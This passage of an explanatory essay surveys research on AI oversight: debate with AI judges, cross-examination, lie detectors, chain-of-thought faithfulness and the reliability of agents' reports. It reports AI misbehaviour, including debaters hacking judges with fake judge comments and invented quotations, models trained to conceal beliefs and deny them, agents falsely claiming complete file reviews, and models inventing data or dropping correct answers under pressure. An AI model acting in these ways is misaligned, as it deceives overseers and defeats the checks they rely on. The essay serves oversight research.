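Few people would consult an AI system they expected to be wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic situation. They gave 192 people difficult questions and a chatbot that was right on 75% of them. They told participants that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a debate without replies. Reading both arguments made them more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but not overall.

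Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who thinks an AI system is usually right may therefore favour evidence that supports its answers. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants research the chatbot's answers online. The participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. Some participants credited their success to cross-examining the model. On factual questions, however, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, so this doesn't prove that the questioning made their answers worse. But the participants could have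 outperformed the model just by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

Debate therefore has to improve on simply trusting the AI system. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a judge who hears a debate picks the true side 70% of the time. If an overseer replaces the system's answers with the judge's verdicts, the number of right answers falls from 90 to 70. But the overseer could instead send the answers the judge rejects to a reliable expert. The judge will reject 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 27 of the 90 right ones, and once the expert has checked those 34, only 3 errors remain. So debate can help even when the judge is less accurate than the system, provided that an expert is available and has time for 34 questions.

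### When the judge is an AI system

People can't judge every answer a developer might want to check, so many proposals use a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave such models the same questions and debates they had given people.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
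| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and it could still mislead them. To get judges who started out wrong, the researchers instructed the models to hold false beliefs about the topic. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned point of view and also to abandon that view if it heard good enough reasons. The results may depend on how each model reconciled the two.

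Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges. Without special instructions, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, nearly the same rate as people. When the researchers gave it the beliefs and background of particular participants, and the debaters also knew these details, it was right after 78.5%.

Elasky and colleagues come closest to explaining why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their experiments, one model writes a computer program or solves a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which the first model defends its own solution and is not required to argue for an answer it thinks is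 wrong.

Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, though in one of the three the gain fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs it did nothing. Elasky and colleagues found two things that separated the pairs:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had nothing to learn from it.
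- The judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the solution for itself in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% of those from debates. Once it had a critic, it mostly summarised the argument.

With only five pairs, the researchers can't say which condition matters more, because the successful pairs met both and the unsuccessful ones met neither. Both conditions are easy to test before using debate, and both have counterparts in court. Many of the defendants in Garrett and Neufeld's transcripts had nobody on their side who understood the forensic science better than the jury did.

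When debate worked, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. Opposing experts did worse with mock jurors, who became more sceptical of both good and bad research.

The effect of debate also depends on the gap in capability between judge and debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton's 2024 experiments found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. A judge needs to be weak enough to benefit from help but strong enough to use it. A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, also reports that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. That threshold doesn't seem to be set by skill at the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and still benefited from debate, while a judge that could solve 59% of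 the programming problems did not.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

Debaters in these experiments often have to defend an answer after the other side has refuted it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried removing this requirement. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right. In some trials the models debated and had to keep their positions. In others they looked for the specific point where they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A much weaker model then gave the final verdict.

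Judges were right 62.1% of the time when the models cooperated and 49.2% of the time when they debated, which is about the same as guessing between the two answers. Judges did better than in the debates, at 57.0%, when they read two separate sets of arguments in which neither model responded to the other.

But the judge contributed almost nothing to the cooperative result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the trials the researchers examined, the judge accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method mostly measures whether two models can resolve their disagreements. On average, the stronger model in each pair had started with the right answer 64.6% of the time, so an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and using that model's initial answer.

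Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer, which is reasonable for catching ordinary mistakes. But much of the case for debate concerns AI systems that might not be honest, and two dishonest systems could easily agree on a falsehood. A court faces a similar problem when two parties settle and ask the judge to approve the terms. The settlement may well be fair, but the judge no longer hears anyone argue against it. With stronger judges, cooperation also lost its advantage, and debate worked about three points better.

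### What debaters learn from the judge

In most of these experiments, the researchers prompted existing models to debate rather than training them to win as Irving and colleagues had proposed. Training could make honest debaters better at exposing errors, but it could also teach debaters judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors or biases.

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first attempt that did. In the most informative experiment so far, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training, so they could check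 whether the judge's approval still matched the correct answers.

A solver called Alice first trained with no opponent. Its accuracy rose for a while and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice had learned to write comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

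The researchers then added a critic, Bob, who reads Alice's solution and tries to persuade the judge that it is wrong. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, for example, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model in different roles, and training improves both.

With Bob present, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak. That stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

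In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which was biased towards long arguments, sided with Bob on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, Bob objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problem, and when the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. In one version, the researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because the reward favoured attacks.

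In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an informal account of the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's conduct mostly doesn't matter, because after training the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, except that Bob may also lie. On this view, Alice learns to write solutions that survive even unfair attacks. But they concede that the word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error, and that Alice could then get away with it.

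Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment that supports both points. Training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first and denounced it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. So debate can produce a better solver while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may suit a developer who wants only the solver, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to rely on the verdict.

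Letting a debater reply to criticism can help. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the weakened judge, the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy both held up better when Alice could answer Bob's critique. Replies made almost no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which used untrained debaters. This may be because untrained critics seldom fabricate objections, so a reply has less to correct.

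Researchers still don't know how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Kenton and colleagues found no improvement over the solver-only method when the critic was a fixed model. But they also cite another group that imitated training by selecting each side's best attempts and found that improving the critic added little.

Another result complicates the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because it suggests that a debater can recognise the correct answer and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues separately trained Bob, using the correct answers, to persuade the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured. He could learn to recognise which solutions were correct, but he improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent to reward him reliably.

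### More than one judge

A trick that works on one judge may not work on another, so several judges might be harder to hack. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a varied jury might reduce the danger from a judge's systematic errors. Carro and colleagues credit them with the idea and tested several kinds of jury.

Voting worked best for people. Majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not help people, who were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

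Part of the gain from voting is arithmetic. Suppose three people are each right 48% of the time before a debate and 61% after it, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote will be right 47% of the time before and 66% after, a gain of 19 points instead of 13. The gain grows because a majority vote favors the answer each member is more likely to choose, even more strongly than the members do individually. If a debate left each member slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the jury would be wrong even more often.

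AI judges often make correlated mistakes. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve the results. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The copies tended to join the majority, and a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (26% of the time) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (18%).

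When the researchers combined models from different companies and gave them different personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. They changed both at once, so they can't tell which helped. Using different companies' models is more promising, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes whatever persona they have.

These experiments don't yet show that a jury resists judge hacking, because the debaters had not trained against any judge. A debater who trains against seven judges can look for arguments that work on most of them, and length and emphatic language might be enough to persuade most of them.

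### Questions that someone has already answered

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so they use mathematics problems with an answer key, programs they can test, or facts they can look up. An overseer will most need help with questions that have no answer key, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a new system is safe to release. On those questions, the judge may have no settled facts to check against and may find it harder to tell a good argument from a persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their results apply to such questions.

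Elasky and colleagues ran debates about programming problems and, by reading them, noticed cases where a benchmark's tests, which served as the answer key, did not match its written instructions. This suggests that debate can sometimes help researchers correct the standard they use to judge it.

The debates are also very short. Those that Carro and colleagues showed to people had at most 600 words, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. Experiments like this can't show that judges would cope with longer debates.

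Fixed positions have another weakness, because a dishonest AI system could choose which falsehood to defend and would do best to pick one that its judge is likely to believe. In the debates that Carro and colleagues generated, the researchers wrote both the true statement and the false one. The experiments therefore measure how judges do against an average lie, but an overseer also has to worry about the most convincing one.

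Researchers could close the easier of these gaps by running longer debates and letting trained debaters choose their own false claims, while still using questions with known answers. For questions without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models against a weak judge and using a much stronger model, kept out of the training, to decide who was right. This would show whether the weak judge agrees with the stronger model, but an argument that fools the judge might fool the stronger model too.

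## Can questioning an AI system expose a false claim?

Debate needs a second AI system with a reason to object. An overseer without one can still question the system that made the claim. Unlike a trial lawyer, the overseer can easily reset the conversation and ask again as if for the first time. How much the questioning reveals depends on why the claim is false.

Suppose a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, when the right answer is 1932. There are several possible explanations:

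- **Honest error:** the model learned the wrong year and gives 1931 whenever anyone asks.
- **Guess:** the model has no settled answer, and in ten fresh conversations it gives several different years.
- **Deliberate falsehood:** the model answers 1932 in an ordinary conversation, but 1931 when its instructions, goal or training favour the wrong answer.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary prompts. This doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a language model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. We therefore can't assume that models will lie less as they learn more.

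### Looking for contradictions

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed their method from the courtroom. One language model, the examiner, questions another about a factual claim it has made:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the other model answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
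3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, the researchers count the claim as rejected.

In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the model named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. The same model can both make claims and examine them if it gets different instructions for each role.

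ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Across four sets of questions, this method caught 76 to 84% of the false claims, and 82 to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18 to 36%. On one set of trivia questions, about 23% of ChatGPT's claims were false. At the published rates, an overseer starting with 1,000 of these claims would keep about 780, about 6% of them false, and throw out about 34 true ones.

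The method mostly failed when the model's wrong answers were consistent with each other. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six corners and eight faces), and it repeated this when the examiner asked how many corners an octahedron has. Among the examinations the researchers read in which the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong answer under questioning in about 80%. Cross-examination of this kind is therefore good at catching guesses, which tend to change, but much worse at catching errors that the model repeats consistently.

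Cohen and colleagues also had models make up false answers on purpose, and ChatGPT, acting as examiner, rejected 87 to 99% of them. But the prompts asked the model only to answer questions about its claim, and a model that tried to keep its false answers consistent would be harder to catch. The rates may also differ for newer models, depending on how many of their remaining mistakes are guesses.

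### When nobody knows the right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in answers that nobody could check directly. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. In general, the tester picks questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on that stand in some relation *P*, which guarantees that their true answers stand in a relation *Q*. The model *f* passes if

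*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't reveal which.

The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers did this to 200,000 such positions. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and its rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them, or about 180. Even a beginner could see that something was wrong in those cases. When the researchers used a search program to look for bad cases instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many serious failures. This is a good reason to have an AI system questioned by someone who is trying to find its failures.

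They also asked GPT-4 to forecast future events and scored how far its answers broke four rules. The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Example | GPT-4's violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | Women will or won't hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | Two versions of a question about banana exports | 12.5% |
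| Some quantities can only move in one direction | The number of people who have climbed Everest by a given year | 16.0% |
| Related probabilities must fit together (Bayes' rule) | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 58.8% |

The last figure is less alarming than it looks because the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy for Bayes' rule. A difference of just over four percentage points therefore counted as a violation, compared with more than 20 points for an event and its opposite.

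Passing these checks doesn't show that a forecast is any good. A model that answered 50% to every question about probabilities would satisfy all three rules about them but provide no information about the future. A developer can also fix one check without fixing the underlying problem. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise amounts to about five questions, so it may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement extended to other checks. An overseer should therefore keep some checks secret from the developer, as a police interviewer withholds the fingerprint evidence.

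### Questions that have nothing to do with the lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues had a stranger idea. They suspected that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently, even questions about something else. Their lie detector works like this:

1. After the suspected lie, the tester asks a fixed yes-or-no question, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" or "Is Venezuela located in Asia?"
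2. The tester records the answer, resets the conversation to the moment after the suspected lie, and asks the next question, until the model has answered all 48.
3. A simple statistical formula turns the 48 answers into a probability that the model lied. The researchers fitted the formula to examples in which GPT-3.5 had followed instructions to lie or to be honest.

Given one lie and one honest answer, the detector almost always rated the lie as more suspicious, including on subjects not in its training examples. Even nonsense questions helped, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The detector did less well when the model lied to achieve a goal, for example as a salesperson hiding a phone's short battery life, rating the lie as more suspicious 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the model agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, the detector rated that answer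 as more suspicious than an honest one only 42% of the time, although a version of the detector that used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" reached 74%.

The detector seems to pick up whether the model is in the middle of a run of lies. Its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie again. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector didn't flag them. It is therefore useless against honest errors, and it may also miss deliberate falsehoods, because a model might lie about one subject and answer everything else truthfully.

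In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested models of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 versions of recent open models to hide something specific. One version, for example, treated every user as a woman, so it used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. But when a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. Its private reasoning, which the researchers could read, stated that the user was female and that the model should deny knowing this.

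The researchers scored each method separately on lies and honest answers, then averaged the two scores. The method of asking unrelated questions scored 85% when the original models were told to lie, but 50% on the trained models, the same as guessing. It still ranked lies above honest answers 62% of the time, somewhat more often than chance, so part of the problem was the cutoff for calling an answer a lie. The training may not be the cause, because the method also did little better than chance when the researchers used instructions instead of training to produce the gender secret. It seems to work poorly on narrow lies however they are produced.

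Other methods held up better. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, on the activity as the model answers whether it has lied. The probe's score fell from 81% to 65%. A second AI model that read the first model's private reasoning scored 82%, but this method had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

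Even 82% accuracy would be too low for many uses. If ten of 1,000 answers are lies, a detector that correctly classifies 82% of the lies and 82% of the honest answers will flag about eight lies and 178 honest answers. Cooney and colleagues conclude that present methods can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

Questioners can also tailor their questions to the conversation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset with 13 kinds of follow-up, including questions about the model's sources, its confidence and what its answer implies. Some follow-ups come after one to three unrelated exchanges.

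### Asking the model whether it lied

GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked, "Did you just lie?", but some newer models do. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) recorded models' answers in a neutral conversation, then pressured them to answer differently. In one scenario, a model playing a drug company's spokesperson blamed a recall on packaging, although its instructions mentioned possible contamination. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer 98 to 99% of the time. Gemma 3 27B did so 46 to 80% of the time, depending on the type of lie and the form of the question, and smaller models did about as well as guessing.

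Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a part may stay in character, and that the third-person question avoids this problem.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found something similar without making models lie. They used two Qwen3 models that often, but not always, give false answers about subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen protests. When they presented a model's answer as if another model had written it, the model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. When they asked the smaller model directly about its last response, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An overseer who doubts an answer should therefore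 paste it into a new conversation and ask what is wrong with it.

Developers can also train models to admit misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 work, in which models learned to write a separate confession after the main answer. OpenAI rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task, so admitting a fault carried no penalty, much like a promise not to prosecute. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. Also in 2025, Li and colleagues found that models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted to hidden goals. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest persona in a removable add-on, which developers switch off while the model does its main task, so that training the persona can't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

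Training a model on one kind of lie may not help much with another. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma to say whether it had lied. For the kinds of lie it was trained on, Gemma went from ranking lies as more likely to be dishonest than honest answers 60% of the time to doing so 95% of the time. For other kinds, it reached only 70 to 75%, barely better than without training.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests models with 14 hidden behaviours and finds that the confession rate depends heavily on the behaviour and on the wording of the question. A comparison model with no planted behaviour gave a detailed confession about wanting to maximise engagement and data, and the wording of the question largely determined the details. Without independent evidence, an overseer could not have told that this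 confession was false.

A direct question can still be worth asking, because a model's admission can show people what to check. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its models hiding mistakes and making up data. *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"* (李) reports that one model could not find the figures it needed, invented plausible historical values and concealed this until someone explicitly asked.

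### Reasons that leave out the cause

An overseer can ask how a model reached an answer rather than whether the answer is true. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

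In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, which acknowledged the hints 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. The differences between models had more to do with who trained them and how than with their size. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

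Young also used a keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answers, and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. Someone who sees only the answer therefore gets a much less complete account than someone who can also read the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, although models that reason at length did better. One sign is that a model gives contradictory answers to two questions and a different argument for each. If a model agrees that the Danube is longer than the Rhine and also that the Rhine is longer than the Danube, at least one of its explanations must be wrong.

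A model can give an unfaithful explanation without lying. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, models learned from examples that a star marked the right answer, then chose starred wrong answers and gave reasons that never mentioned the star. The researchers labelled this as lying, but they admit that the model may have had no access to the real cause and simply produced a plausible reason. When they had GPT-5 review the labels in their whole dataset, about a quarter of the labels changed. Smith and Chughtai (2025) warn that many of the difficulties in evaluating deception detectors also apply to follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?"

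These studies identified what influenced the answer by removing the hint and asking again, and an overseer can often do the same. The lawyers in the Texas explosion case could have given ChatGPT the engineer's material again without his request for a report that cleared 3M. If the conclusion had changed, they would have learned more than by asking ChatGPT for its reasons.

### Which falsehoods each method can catch

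| Method | Honest error | Guess | Deliberate falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination for contradictions | Only if it conflicts with the model's other answers | Well | Only if the model fails to keep its story straight |
| Consistency checks | Only if it breaks a rule the tester thought of | Well | Same as for errors |
| Unrelated questions | No | Probably not | Well if the model is lying about everything, poorly if the lie is narrow |
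| Asking whether the model lied | Seldom, unless the model recognises the mistake on rereading | Sometimes | Well with some large models, especially in the third person |
| Trained confession | Only mistakes the model can recognise | Sometimes | Often, but with some false confessions |
| Reading the reasoning | If a faulty step is visible | If the reasoning mentions doubt | If the reasoning reveals it |

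The hardest error for all of these methods to expose is a false claim that fits everything else the model has learned. Consistency tests won't detect it, and questioning won't produce an admission because the model isn't lying. The overseer needs evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement, a document or the files that an AI agent left behind. Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can detect tests, because it may behave differently when it doesn't detect one.

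### Right answers withdrawn

Questioning can also make a model abandon a correct answer, as it did with the child witnesses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) measured this by asking models "Are you sure?" after they answered. GPT-4 changed its first answer 32% of the time, and Claude 1.3 changed its answer 86% of the time. The models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 27% on average across six sets of questions. Its stated confidence fell only from about 91% in the first answer to 85% in the second, so a user could not have relied on it to notice the errors.

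How a model responds to a challenge depends heavily on the form of the challenge. Cohen and colleagues had also asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, but required a yes or a no. Their figures imply that it stood by about 95% of its claims on the trivia questions, including most of the false ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies a related problem in SycEval, a benchmark for this kind of retraction. One of its challenges suggests a particular answer and another only expresses doubt, so comparing them mixes up two effects. The challenge that only expresses doubt also ends with a demand for "a CONCISE response!!!"

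*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that whether a model gives in or corrects itself when challenged depends on how much it is allowed to write before answering. With room to reason, even a challenge that contains no new information can prompt it to find a mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports less encouraging experiments, in which challenges without a reason led models to abandon right answers, and neither these challenges nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones.

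The arithmetic for eyewitnesses applies here too. If a model is right 90% of the time, a challenge that overturns 5% of its right answers has to correct more than 45% of its wrong ones to improve accuracy. So the more accurate a model already is, the more likely a routine "Are you sure?" is to lower its accuracy.

An overseer can avoid most of this harm by keeping the first answer and asking the model the same question in a new conversation, without mentioning any doubt. If the two answers differ, the model was probably guessing, and someone should look up the answer before relying on either.

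## Which courtroom safeguards carry over to AI oversight?

Some courtroom safeguards are stronger when applied to AI systems, and others are weaker. A lawyer usually gets one chance to cross-examine a witness, who remembers the earlier questions. An overseer can copy an AI system, reset it, ask it the same question a thousand times and, with access to its weights, record what happens inside it. But an AI system has no clear stake in avoiding a penalty, its developer may train it on the results of the questioning, and a second AI used to challenge its claims may make the same mistakes.

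| Safeguard | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oath and penalty | Only through a person or company | The system has nothing settled to lose |
| Commitment before seeing the evidence | Mostly | It pins down a vague claim, though an agent may already have the records |
| Prior statements | With changes | The overseer can get as many as it likes, but honest answers also vary |
| Separation of witnesses | Partly | Copies can agree without conferring |
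| Pretrial disclosure | Yes | AI agents leave detailed records |
| Opposing expert | Partly | Two models may share a blind spot |
| Named human sponsor | Partly | A person can answer for how they used and checked the system, but seldom for how it works |
| Burden of proof on the proponent | Yes | The proponent usually has the records |
| Exclusion of untested evidence | With changes | The overseer can limit what it does with a claim |

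### Penalties and sponsors

Witnesses under oath have a reason to tell the truth because they can go to prison for perjury. For an AI system, the closest substitute is training, in which a developer gives false statements a low score so that the model makes fewer of them. But this depends on a grader that can spot them. Suppose a false claim of success earns one point if the grader believes it, an honest admission of failure earns nothing, and the grader catches one false claim in ten. Admitting failure then scores better on average only if the penalty for a caught falsehood is more than nine points. Even a large penalty may teach the model to make false claims that the grader misses instead of telling the truth.

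Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that a grader who believes claims of success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work. They cite a model that predicted the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. An overseer who wants to keep relying on a test should therefore not use its results in training.

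Penalties can still work on the people who vouch for an AI system's work. A programmer who approves the work can lose their job, and a company can lose money or customers. But the expert in the Texas explosion trial signed a report that ChatGPT had mostly written, so a signature alone gives little assurance. The overseer should ask the sponsor what they personally checked. An answer such as "I ran the payment tests on the version we released" can be tested, and the sponsor can be held to it.

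### Asking before showing the evidence

Police interviewers who hold back their evidence rely on the suspect not knowing what that evidence is. But an AI agent often has the record of its own work in front of it, so it could make its account match the record, though in practice agents often don't.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of what they had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file. In 622 of those runs, without having been told to hide anything, it either said it had reviewed everything or did not mention the gap.

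The researchers counted 409 explicit false claims of a complete review, and only 366 runs in which the agent had opened every file. So even if every agent in those 366 runs claimed a complete review, more than half of all such claims were false. The agents that made false claims also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

Asking the system first is still useful because it makes the claim specific. "I reviewed the code" is too vague to check, but an overseer can compare a list of reviewed files with a log. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues also fixes the claim, so a system can't get around a failed check by quietly changing what the claim meant.

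### A thousand prior statements

A witness who tells two different stories looks unreliable because most honest people are fairly consistent. Language models vary more. In 100 reviews, Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39, admitted a gap in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. One candid report is therefore weak evidence that the next will be candid. Before treating a contradiction as a sign of error, an overseer needs to know how often the model contradicts itself after a correct answer. Repetition also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

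An overseer can use a model's past more freely than a court can use a witness's. Courts restrict evidence of bad character, partly because jurors may hold a person's past against them instead of deciding the case. There is little reason to protect a model this way. Its error rate on similar tasks is some of the best evidence available, provided the developer hasn't changed the model since that rate was measured.

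### Witnesses who agree without conferring

Courts often keep witnesses out of the room while others testify, so that they can't adjust their stories to match. An overseer can separate copies of a model completely by questioning them in different conversations. However, people who tell the same detailed lie have usually agreed on it beforehand, while copies of a model may invent the same detail independently, so their agreement on ordinary facts is weak evidence. Separation still works when the answers have to satisfy known rules, as with a claim to have coloured a map in three colours so that no neighbouring regions match.

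Models often make the same mistakes, sometimes even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although there was no publicly stated connection between them.

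More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It warns that as models' mistakes become harder to spot, people may rely more on AI overseers, which are increasingly likely to make the same mistakes.

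The problem also affects recent models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

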